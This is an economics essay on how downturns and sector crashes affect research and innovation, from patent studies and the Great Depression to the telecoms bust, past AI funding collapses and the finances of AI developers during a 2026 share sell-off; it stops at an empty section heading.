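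In a boom that will be followed by a slump, trying the new type costs $10 million and gains $4.8 million, so the firm stays with the familiar product. In a slump that will be followed by a boom, trying the new type costs $6 million and gains $8 million, so the firm explores. This result depends on the recovery, because if the slump continues, the gain is only $4.8 million and the firm again does better not to explore.

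Exploration may also fall in booms for a more practical reason. When a factory can't keep up with orders or its production line fails, managers often borrow the engineers who designed the product, leaving them less time for new ideas. Manso and colleagues think this is especially common in semiconductors.

To measure exploration, they compared the technical fields of a firm's patents in one year with those of its patents from the previous five years:

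Exploration = 1 − Σ(aₖbₖ) / (√Σaₖ² × √Σbₖ²)

Here aₖ is field k's share of this year's patents, and bₖ is its share of the earlier patents. A carmaker that filed half of its earlier patents on engines and half on brakes scores 0 if it keeps the same split this year, 0.5 if it files half on engines and half on batteries, and 1 if it files only on batteries.

The data cover 1,893 listed US manufacturers from 1958 to 2008. R&D spending and the number of patents rose with the output of a firm's industry, as in earlier studies, but exploration fell. When output rose by one standard deviation, exploration fell by 0.18 standard deviations, or 0.12 after allowing for changes that affected every industry in the same year. The fall was 0.35 in strongly cyclical industries and 0.16 in the others. It was also about twice as large at firms with good credit ratings as at firms with poor ones, which fits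 the idea that a firm needs money to take advantage of a slump. The published version, *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle* (2022), also reports that firms explore more in contractions, especially in cyclical industries.

These effects are smaller than they sound. Industries differ so much in size that a one-standard-deviation increase is a fivefold increase in output, and no recession changes output by nearly that much. For a 10% fall in output, the estimates imply the average exploration score rises from 0.40 to about 0.404, and by only about 0.007 even in cyclical industries. The same fall in output is associated with a cut of almost 4% in R&D spending.

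Part of the effect may also come from how the score is calculated. If the carmaker files ten patents in a good year, five on engines and five on brakes, it scores 0. If it files only one patent in a bad year, on engines, it scores 0.29, even though engines are one of its oldest fields. Firms file fewer patents in slumps, so their scores would tend to rise even if they explored no more than before. When Manso and colleagues looked only at firms with at least ten patents in a year, the estimated effect fell by almost half. The pattern therefore seems real, but smaller than the main estimate suggests.

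They also checked the result with citations. In expansions, firms' patents contained more citations to earlier patents, including the firms' own, which suggests that the firms were building on familiar technology. But this check used the total number of citations, which rises whenever a firm files more patents. After allowing for changes common to all industries, citations grew no faster than patents did, so the check adds little evidence.

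### Unusual combinations are more common in upturns

Silvestri, Riccaboni and Della Malva (2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Sailing in all Winds*. They studied 166,168 patents that 1,076 listed US manufacturers obtained between 1980 and 2000, and found that patents were more unconventional when the industry's output was high.

The patent office assigns most patents to several narrow technical categories. Silvestri and colleagues took every pair of categories on a patent and counted how many US patents from the previous five years had the same pair. They compared this number, J, with the number μ that would be expected if categories combined at random:

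Conventionality of a pair = (J − μ) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the random number. For example, suppose there are 100,000 patents, of which 1,000 are in one category and 500 in another. Chance alone would put five patents in both, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If 27 patents are in both, the pair scores about 10 and is conventional. If only three are, it scores about −0.9 and is unusual. A patent's own score is the median of its pairs, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means a more unconventional patent. One of the most unconventional, which the instrument maker Agilent applied for in 1999, combined database maintenance with a method for matching strands of DNA.

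They argue that unusual combinations fail more often, and that firms take such risks when they have money to spare and expect demand to grow, but prefer projects with more predictable returns in a downturn. The patent-level results do not directly support the role of money, because a firm's dependence on outside finance had no significant effect on how unconventional its patents were.

This effect is also small. The estimates imply that a 10% fall in industry output lowers a patent's unconventionality by about 1.5% of a standard deviation. In the other study, the same fall raises exploration by about 1.2% of a standard deviation. The effects run in opposite directions, but both suggest that an ordinary recession only slightly changes the kind of research companies do.

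### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings can both be right, because Manso and colleagues measure whether a field is new to the firm, while Silvestri and colleagues measure whether a combination of technologies is rare among all US patents. If a carmaker files its first patents on an ordinary type of battery, it is exploring, but the patents are conventional. If a company with long experience in databases and genetics combines the two, the patent is unconventional, but the company hasn't entered a new field.

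So a downturn may lead firms into fields that are new to them but already developed by other firms. This would make sense for a company whose main market has collapsed, since it needs new customers but can't take much technical risk. Testing this explanation would require applying both measures to the same patents.

The studies also weight large firms differently. The exploration study counts each firm equally in each year, so it describes the typical firm that patents. The other study's main analysis counts each patent equally, and the 60 firms that had patents in every year produced 60% of the patents. The difference in dates probably matters less, because Manso and colleagues got much the same result when they left out the years after 1999.

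Neither study gives good evidence that downturns produce more inventions that are new to the world. Silvestri and colleagues came closest to testing this by looking at patents that combined categories for the first time ever, about 3% of the total. These patents were also somewhat more common in upturns, but the link was much weaker and less certain.

Silvestri and colleagues did find one advantage for downturns. Later patents cited a firm's unconventional patents more often if the firm produced them when its industry was weak, and those patents were associated with a higher market value for the firm. Firms may choose their risky projects more carefully when money is short. But they may also patent only their best inventions in a slump, and an unusual patent has fewer rivals for citations when other firms produce few of them. The researchers warn that valuable firms could also simply produce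 more unconventional patents, which would explain the link with market value.

The studies of start-ups gave similarly mixed results on how novel their patents are in recessions.

### A larger share of a smaller total

Even if exploration takes up a larger share of research in a downturn, firms may not do more of it. Suppose firms file 100 patents in a normal year, 20 of them exploratory. In a recession they file 85, and the exploratory share rises from 20% to 25%. Exploratory patents rise only from 20 to about 21, while other patents fall from 80 to 64, so the share rises almost entirely because firms do less routine work. If the share had risen only to 23%, exploratory patents would have fallen slightly.

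Manso and colleagues also measured the share of a firm's patents in fields where it had never patented before, which allows a similar calculation with real data. A 10% fall in industry output was associated with a rise in this share of about 0.35 percentage points and a fall in patents of a little over 1%. For a firm that normally files 100 patents, 20 of them in new fields, the number in new fields would barely change, from 20 to 20.1. When the estimates allow for changes common to all industries, the rise in the share is smaller and the fall in patents is larger, so the number in new fields would fall to 19.7.

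The evidence therefore suggests that other research shrinks in a recession while exploratory research stays roughly level and does not surge. This may still matter for growth if exploratory work is more valuable. Manso and colleagues did not test whether it is, and they leave open whether exploration later raises profits or productivity and whether competitors get most of the benefit.

They nevertheless suggest that the economy may gain from some instability, because it prompts firms to explore when exploring is cheap. This follows from their model, in which a firm always has the money to try something and only chooses what to try. The model leaves out firms that close their laboratories or go bankrupt, and the main analysis similarly leaves out a firm in any year it files no patents.

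### Independent inventors and company laboratories

A downturn can also change who invents. The best evidence is from the Great Depression, when patenting fell far more than in any recent recession. According to the USPTO table, US applications fell by 37% between 1929 and 1933 and did not pass their 1929 level until 1965.

In the 1920s, about 70% of US patents came from independent inventors, who worked outside companies much as technology entrepreneurs do today. Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti studied how bank failures affected these inventors by comparing counties where many banks failed with counties in the same state where few did. They also linked patents to census records to find each inventor's age and occupation.

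The published version of *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* reports that patenting by independent inventors fell by 13% more in harder-hit counties than in others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the Depression, but the gap lasted for 70 years. Young and inexperienced inventors were the most likely to stop patenting, probably because they had fewer savings and contacts to fall back on.

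A shortage of money seems to explain more of the fall than a shortage of customers does. Other measures of local financial trouble gave similar results, while unemployment and falling retail sales did not. Banks rarely lent to independent inventors directly, so the bank failures probably indicate a wider loss of local money, including the savings of people who might have backed an invention.

Large companies offset part of the loss by increasing their patenting in the harder-hit counties relative to other counties. Young and inexperienced inventors accounted for much of the increase, which suggests that some people who could no longer afford to invent on their own took jobs in company laboratories. New companies patented less. The gains at large companies fit Nanda and Nicholas's finding that few companies with laboratories were badly exposed to the bank failures.

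Patent quality also offset part of the fall, because independent inventors mainly gave up their weaker patents. An earlier version of *Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, found no visible change in the number of later citations even though the number of patents had dropped. Over the long run, large companies in the harder-hit areas produced more patents and received more citations.

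But the move into companies was not clearly an improvement. Before the Depression, independent inventors' patents were better on average than those of companies. In one sample of patents from 1928 and 1929, patents filed between 1975 and 2000 cited 36% of those from independent inventors, compared with 25% to 30% of those from companies with laboratories. Independent inventors can also pursue ideas that no employer wants, and such ideas may have been lost even if total citations did not fall.

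It is also hard to say how much of the change the Depression caused, because invention was already moving into companies, which could raise more money and handle more complex technology. Independent patenting fell most in technologies that needed a lot of outside finance, which fits the view that the Depression sped up this move.

A downturn can reduce invention even among people who keep their jobs. Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend (2021) found that US employees whose homes lost value after 2008 produced less inventive work. Employees worried about their mortgages may prefer safe projects that protect their jobs, even when managers want them to try something new. If so, companies may not be able to reassign researchers as easily as the redirection argument assumes.

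### Technological progress in the 1930s

The 1930s are the best-known example of rapid technological progress during a slump. Alexander Field argued in 2003 that they were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. He based this on productivity, whereas the fall in patent applications suggests the opposite.

The two measures can differ because productivity rises when firms put an invention to use, which may be years after someone patents it. So one objection to Field's argument is that the 1930s benefited from earlier research. Manso and colleagues' examples of Depression inventions include neoprene, a synthetic rubber that DuPont invented in 1930, and nylon, which it invented in 1935. Neoprene appeared only a year after the crash, so the research behind it probably began during the boom. DuPont's success is better evidence that a rich company can keep a good laboratory going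 through a slump than that the slump led to new ideas.

Another objection is that public spending produced some of the gains. Governments built many roads in the 1930s, and better roads let transport and wholesale firms move more goods with the same number of workers, even if no company changed its research. This gain is still technological progress in Field's sense, but it came from a decision to spend public money and would not follow automatically from another crash.

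Babina and her co-authors suggest their findings help reconcile the technological progress Field describes in the 1930s with the damage the Depression did, because large companies hired inventors who could no longer work alone and so produced better patents. This is plausible, but their evidence on companies compares harder-hit areas with others, while Field's claim is about the whole country. Nobody can observe how productive the 1930s would have been without the Depression. Field's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a long slump stops technological progress, but much weaker evidence that the Depression caused the progress of the 1930s.

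## What happened when one technology's funding collapsed

When a single sector crashes, unlike in most recessions, other fields can take on the money and staff that leave, so national research totals may barely change. Equipment is harder to move. A telecoms company can dismiss its engineers, but its buried cable stays in place and keeps working, even under a new owner.

A crash can affect a field's companies, its research and the use of its technology in different ways. After the telecoms and internet crash of 2000, many companies failed and research shrank, but internet use kept growing. The two AI funding collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s started differently, because funders were largely reacting to disappointing results.

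### The telecoms boom and bust

Telecoms companies built networks far ahead of demand in the late 1990s. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and traces both to changes in technology and regulation. These changes made the market very hard to predict, and forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

Rival companies also built for the same customers. A Maryland telecoms consultant told Gerena, writing for a Richmond Fed magazine in 2003, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fibre-optic cable next to cable installed a month earlier. The companies dug up so many streets that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches.

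A forecasting error can stop construction even while use is growing fast. Suppose a company's network is full at 100 units of traffic. The company expects traffic to double every year, so over three years it expands the network to carry 800. If traffic actually grows by 50% a year, it reaches only about 340 after three years, and the company needs no new capacity for another two years. Its construction spending can fall to almost nothing in that time.

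US business investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew by an average of 24% a year after inflation between 1995 and 2000, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001. Even after that fall, it was more than twice its 1995 level. It grew slightly in 2002 and by 21% in 2003.

Telecoms took longer to recover, partly because the industry had borrowed so much. Noam (2006) reports that it built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide and that its capital spending halved. Equipment makers collapsed and telecoms R&D "withered". The industry stabilised only in 2004, and Noam expected further booms and busts.

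The equipment makers paid for their research out of sales to network companies, so their research budgets shrank when construction stopped. Lucent, which owned Bell Laboratories, and its Canadian rival Nortel each cut more than half of its staff within about three years of the peak, and cut its R&D by roughly half. Some of Lucent's staff moved to companies it spun off, so not all of those jobs disappeared. R&D by all US businesses fell by only 6.6% between 2000 and 2002, so the national total gives little idea of what happened to telecoms research.

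The unused fibre later proved useful. Engineers can make an existing strand carry far more data by replacing the equipment at its ends, so cable from the 1990s did not become obsolete as traffic grew. Internet companies could buy or lease it cheaply, which made online video and other data-heavy services less expensive to offer. Companies would have laid some of this cable later anyway, so the main benefit was that the capacity was available earlier and cost its new users less.

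Cheap capacity helped network users, but it probably prolonged the slump in network research. A company that can lease idle fibre has less reason to order new equipment, which leaves equipment makers with less money for R&D.

The satellite phone company Iridium is a more extreme example of equipment remaining usable after its owner went bankrupt. According to Caslon, Iridium invested about $6 billion in its satellites and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, less than a year after its service began. Private investors then bought it for $25 million, or about 0.4% of the system's cost. The new owners could keep the satellites running without earning back the original $6 billion.

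### How many internet companies survived

About half of the internet start-ups in one large sample survived the dot-com crash, despite its reputation for wiping them out. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, used the records of a US venture capital fund that received business proposals from 1998 to 2002. Of the 788 internet companies in their sample, all of which had launched a website with something to sell, 48% were still running in 2004.

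This figure counts a business as a survivor if another company bought it and kept its service going. Counting all 57 such businesses as failures would lower the survival rate to about 41%. The sample also leaves out about 200 proposed internet companies that never launched. Companies were still closing when the study ended. In 2004, 19% of those remaining shut down, a higher rate than in any of the previous four years.

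Even so, the closures were not unusual for a new industry. Among companies that were still operating at the end of 1999, an average of 14% closed each year. The rate was 15% among US carmakers in the 1900s, and 30% among tyre makers in 1921, the worst year of that industry's shakeout. Penicillin makers left their industry at a lower rate, about 6% a year.

Goldfarb and his co-authors suggest that the boom may have produced too few internet companies. Investors believed that a start-up had to get big fast, spending heavily to dominate its market before rivals arrived. Anyone who shared this belief had little reason to start a small company in a market where a large one already existed. In a 2006 announcement from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, Kirsch argued that the high survival rate was also a sign of too few companies. But companies could also have survived because they had good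 ideas or low costs, so the rate is only indirect evidence of too little competition.

The evidence is better that getting big fast was a poor strategy for most companies. Companies with venture capital or other private investment were no more likely to survive than those without it, even though investors try to choose the best companies and give them advice as well as money. Online groceries show the difference between the strategy and the technology. Webvan expanded quickly to be first and failed. FreshDirect started from one site in New York and improved its methods before expanding, according to *Lessons of the Last Bubble* in strategy+business.

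If the strategy was the problem, venture investors could have switched to smaller, cheaper start-ups. Instead, new commitments to internet venture funds fell by 98% in under two years. Goldfarb and colleagues explain this with a model in which the pension funds and other institutions that supply the money know less than the venture investors do:

1. Venture investors see one another backing large, expensive start-ups, and copy them even when their own judgement suggests something smaller.
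2. They find out that these start-ups are failing and begin to switch to smaller ones.
3. The institutions learn of the failures later and can't tell which kind of start-up their money is now going into.
4. They also know that venture investors share in profits but bear little of the losses, and so may take too many risks. They therefore stop supplying money altogether.

In this model, good small projects lose their funding along with the bad large ones. The timing partly fits the model, because the size of first-round investments in internet companies rose and fell with the boom. But other economists attribute the same events to irrational enthusiasm among share buyers, and the data do not rule that out.

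A company can also survive after its research stops, since a website can stay open after its owner has dismissed the developers. There is some evidence that inventive companies did better. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-Related IPOs* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) found that internet companies with more patents were more likely to survive after listing on the stock market, even accounting for their finances and whether they had venture capital. Patents on business methods, such as a way of running an online auction, brought no such advantage.

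### What happened to people who joined the boom

A technology boom attracts workers as well as money, and when it ends they might take what they have learned to other fields. The best evidence on this is *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019), which used payroll records to follow skilled workers in France from 1994 to 2015.

The share of newly hired skilled workers who started in information and communications technology rose from 17% before the boom to 31% at its height, then dropped to 19%. Experienced workers accounted for little of the swing. The sector's share of all skilled jobs rose from 12.5% in 1996 to 16.5% in 2001 and was still 15% in 2005, so more than half of the gain remained.

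This suggests that a sector crash redirects people mainly by changing where they take their first job. Engineers already in a field tend to stay in it, though often at a different company, and fewer new ones join them. Research in other fields may therefore gain less from a crash than it would if whole teams switched fields.

The workers who joined during the boom did badly in the long run. The table compares the pay of skilled workers who started in the technology sector with that of similar people who started elsewhere at the same time.

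| First job | Pay at the start | Pay in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | About the same | 6.2% lower |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 4.6% higher | 6.2% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the boom | 2.2% lower | No clear difference |

Over the period to 2015, the boom group earned about €18,400 less in total, after adjusting for the lower value of money earned later.

The loss probably came from something about working in the sector during the boom itself. If the boom had attracted weaker workers, that would not explain why people who started between 1994 and 1996, and so chose the sector before the boom, ended up with the same loss. Lower pay at technology companies after the crash doesn't seem to explain it either, because people who joined from 2003 did not fall behind.

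Losing a job in the crash explains very little of the 10.5 percentage point gap in wage growth. The boom group was more likely to move to a lower-paid job within four years, but allowing for this reduces the gap by at most 0.7 points. Even those in the boom group who stayed with their first employer until 2015 had 8.1 points less wage growth than people in other sectors who did the same.

Hombert and Matray think the most likely cause is that technical skills learned during the boom quickly went out of date. The loss was concentrated among scientists and engineers, while managers in the same sector had no clear loss. It was also larger at companies with a higher share of technical staff. In a newer version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they add that investors gave the most money to companies whose workers later lost the most.

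If this is right, it is also indirect evidence that the technology kept advancing after the crash, because skills from 1999 would otherwise have kept their value. But pay is an imperfect measure of what people know, and the payroll data did not record gains from share options. Hombert and Matray tried to allow for this by treating part of each company's profits as its workers' income, which made little difference. Pay also leaves out any benefit that the workers' efforts brought to other people. In *Beware of tech bubbles*, a summary of their work, Hombert and Matray (2020) accept that the boom may have raised productivity across the economy even though the workers who contributed to it did not gain.

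### Britain's AI cuts after the Lighthill report

British AI research lost support in the 1970s without any crash in share prices. The Science Research Council, a government body that funded academic science, was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers and asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He had never worked in AI and spent about two months on the task. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other researchers.

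Lighthill divided AI into three areas: practical automation, such as reading printed text; computer modeling of the brain and nervous system; and building general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the first two had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and he found the results in robot building even more disappointing. Without a link between the first two areas, he saw little reason to treat AI as a single field.

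One of Lighthill's technical objections was the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, there are a million possible six-step proofs and ten million seven-step proofs. A computer ten times as fast can therefore search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill argued that this cancelled out most of the benefit of better computers for programs that proved theorems.

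The report caused a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview published with its online copy. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982 and led the government to include AI in its Alvey Programme for computing research.

But research continued, some of it under other names. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the four who replied to Lighthill, agreed with him and saw AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply. The AI part of the Alvey Programme was called Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems. A count of grants or papers described as AI would therefore exaggerate how far research fell.

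The cuts had other causes besides poor results. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's letters and papers to show that the Science Research Council gave him early guidance on the direction of his supposedly independent report. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. A reviewer with different views might have recommended more patience based on the same results.

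A shortage of money may also have contributed to the poor results. Donald Michie, who led much of the AI work at Edinburgh, wanted more funding for computers, and Edinburgh had been pressing for the American machine that most US researchers used. That machine would have made the Edinburgh researchers' work easier and let them share programs with American colleagues. But the AI methods that succeeded decades later needed computers millions of times faster, so buying it would not have been enough to solve the main problems.

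Opinions later differed on how the report had affected AI at Edinburgh. The computer scientist Roger Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of the university's AI staff and facilities. Lighthill wrote the next month that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by prompting a change of direction and organisation. He was defending his own work, so his account is weaker evidence than Needham's change of advice.

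American funders also cut back in the 1970s, partly for political reasons. A 1969 law required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency, DARPA, ended a major speech recognition programme in 1976. At IBM, a group led by Frederick Jelinek kept working on speech recognition. The group used statistics about which words tend to follow one another instead of hand-written grammar rules, and this approach later became standard.

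### The failure of specialised AI computers

Companies began spending heavily on AI again in the early 1980s. Most of the money went into expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

The market for Lisp machines failed around 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less money. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers because their rules were expensive to update and often failed in unforeseen situations. DARPA cut its AI funding soon afterwards.

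The Lisp machines left over from this crash were much less useful than idle fibre. Fibre from 1999 could carry more traffic after an upgrade, but a Lisp machine from 1985 soon had no advantage over a cheaper computer. Equipment left over from a crash helps later research only if nothing better replaces it.

Research on neural networks grew during this second collapse. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Interest had fallen after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest networks could not solve some easy problems. A few people kept working on neural networks. Paul Werbos described a way to train more complex networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan published a network for recognising images that influenced many later ones.

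In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularized backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The field's main conference began in 1987, the year the market for Lisp machines failed. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. The failure of one branch of AI did not stop neural networks from advancing, partly because they did not depend on Lisp machines or on the companies that sold expert systems.

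### Whether the cuts slowed AI research

In both episodes, slow progress in AI was a cause of the funding cuts as well as a possible effect of them, so comparing the years before and after the cuts exaggerates the harm they did.

Suppose a field produces 100 useful results a year until its main method reaches its limits, after which it would produce only 60 even with full funding. Funders notice and halve their grants, and output drops to 40. The method's limits account for 40 of the 60 lost results and the cut for only 20, though the whole drop looks like the effect of the cut. Moving the researchers to a better method might do more good than restoring their grants.

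The telecoms crash is a better test in one respect, because fibre networks worked as intended and investors had overestimated how many people would pay for them. But the industry lost customers as well as funding, so equipment makers had less money for research and less reason to develop faster equipment when so much fibre was idle. The case of the German firms whose bank cut lending because of losses abroad separates the effect of losing funding from that of losing customers more clearly than either of these cases.

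The cases are better evidence about which kinds of research continue when funding collapses. Neural networks and statistical speech recognition both survived periods when major funders lost interest, and neither needed much equipment by modern standards. A few people at a university or in a profitable company's laboratory could keep the work going. Large projects that relied on a single funder, such as DARPA's work on speech, were easier to end.

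This evidence probably makes research look more resilient than it was, because histories of AI focus on the ideas that eventually succeeded. If a researcher gave up a promising idea in 1975 for lack of money and nobody returned to it, those histories would leave it out.

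## Which AI research spending a crash would reach

Neural network research survived the AI funding collapse of the late 1980s partly because it needed little equipment. Research on the most capable AI models now depends on data centres that can cost more than $20 billion each. How much a crash would cut this research depends on where each developer gets its money and how much of that money goes on equipment.

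### Who pays for frontier AI research

Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, provide much of the money. They also have older, profitable businesses such as software, advertising and online retail. Four of them and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, together expected capital expenditure of up to $828 billion in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

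Most of these companies can no longer pay for this spending out of their income. In the third quarter of 2026, all of them except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Microsoft's operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, slightly more than its planned capital expenditure.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. They mostly rent their compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models, and they have relied on investors to cover their losses. The table compares revenue with costs at these two developers and at two smaller Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai, which sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

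| Developer | Period | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% |

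The OpenAI figures come from leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. The 2026 figures for Anthropic come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the other rows come from the research group Epoch AI. Within a year, Anthropic went from covering less than half of its costs to covering nearly all of them, so the 2025 figures for the other companies may already be out of date.

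Anthropic also has a large reserve. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that dates the firm's stock market listing to November 2026, reports that it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion by 2045, almost all of it on compute and data centres. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, and $447.5 billion before 2031. Between the end of the first year and the end of 2030, the payments average roughly $116 billion a year, while Anthropic's sales in the third quarter were running at $68 billion a year. Its sales almost cover its present costs, but to meet these commitments it has to keep growing quickly or raise more money.

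### How much of the boom depends on debt

Share bubbles do more damage to the economy when companies have borrowed heavily. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) for November warns that AI companies are borrowing more, that their share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts, and that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

In circular financing, a supplier helps pay for its own sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the chip maker stops investing, its sales and the developer's supply of chips fall together.

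Much of the borrowing doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. A hyperscaler may sign a long lease on another company's data centre, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. US accounting rules don't require the hyperscaler to record the lease until it starts using the building. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, so the debt is not on Meta's books.

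The ECB estimated that by mid-2026 eight companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and Anthropic, had made more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. These are promises to pay over many years, so they are not comparable with one year's spending.

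In a letter of 6 November, Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had already raised their own borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. She added that the effect on other companies' bonds had been small and temporary.

The ECB doesn't think banks have much direct exposure to AI shares and debt, but it warns that losses could reach them through investment funds and other lenders. Banking crises have done lasting damage to patenting in industries that rely on external finance, while other kinds of crisis have not, so an AI crash should do much less harm to research in other fields if banks stay healthy.

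### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell in several steps. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, dropped 2.58% in one day in late October, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026). It dropped another 2.9% on 30 October, after the hyperscalers updated their spending plans and the chip maker Intel gave a poor forecast.

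The largest fall came on 5 November, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, and that the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%. During the day, Nvidia's shares were down 9%, those of its rival AMD 15%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 12%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) adds that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

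Nam (2026) reported in *The AI boom had a really bad week* that shares fell heavily again in the week to 21 November. On 4 December the Nasdaq lost nearly 2% and Nvidia 7.36%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*. Based on Xinhua's figure, the Nasdaq closed that day less than 1% below its 5 November close. The index was still well short of a bear market, although chip makers' shares had fallen much further.

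### Share prices, capital expenditure and research budgets

None of these falls is evidence that anyone cut research. A lower share price takes no money from a company until it needs to sell shares or borrow. The company may then build fewer data centres, but that doesn't mean it does less research.

The $828 billion figure can't show how companies responded to the sell-off, because it comes from plans they gave in October, before the largest fall. By November they had also had ten months to spend the year's budget. Their 2027 budgets will be better evidence.

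Construction could also slow for reasons other than a shortage of money. Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. Delays caused by local opposition may reduce capital expenditure even at companies that can easily afford to build.

Capital expenditure and research are only loosely linked, for two reasons. First, capital expenditure adds to the chips that companies already have. If a company has 100 units of compute, normally adds 60 a year and halves its purchases, it will still have 130 units a year later, less any chips that wear out. Second, the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute and the top five developers together probably used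 less than half, including the compute they used to serve customers. Hyperscalers could therefore build much less while the laboratories kept all their research compute, provided the laboratories could pay for it.

A developer's own capital expenditure is even less informative. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, but almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic rents most of its compute, so that spending counts as a running cost.

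Developers can also cut one kind of research while total spending grows. OpenAI paused its video generator, Sora, and other expensive side projects to control costs, according to TechCentral.ie. Investors had recently given it $122 billion, so this is evidence about OpenAI's priorities rather than the effects of a crash.

### What AI developers spend their money on

Ordinary R&D is mostly labour, but AI developers spend more on compute than on people. Epoch AI's breakdown of costs at three developers gives these shares:

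| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from the documents they published when they sold shares. Epoch AI based Anthropic's figures on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and could not separate staff costs from other costs.

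These figures imply that compute makes up well over half of the cost of AI research. Even if every employee were a researcher, compute would account for about 59% of the combined cost of staff and research compute at Anthropic, 72% at Z.ai and 75% at MiniMax. Some employees work in sales or administration, so the true shares are probably higher.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Compute and infrastructure made up about 64% of its costs that quarter, excluding a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The total includes both research and serving customers, so we can't tell from it whether research has become more or less dependent on compute.

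Only a minority of research compute goes into training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

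A developer short of money could therefore cut its experiments gradually and still release its next model on schedule. Outsiders might not notice until later models turned out worse than they would have been without the cuts.

### Why AI research might fall further than other research

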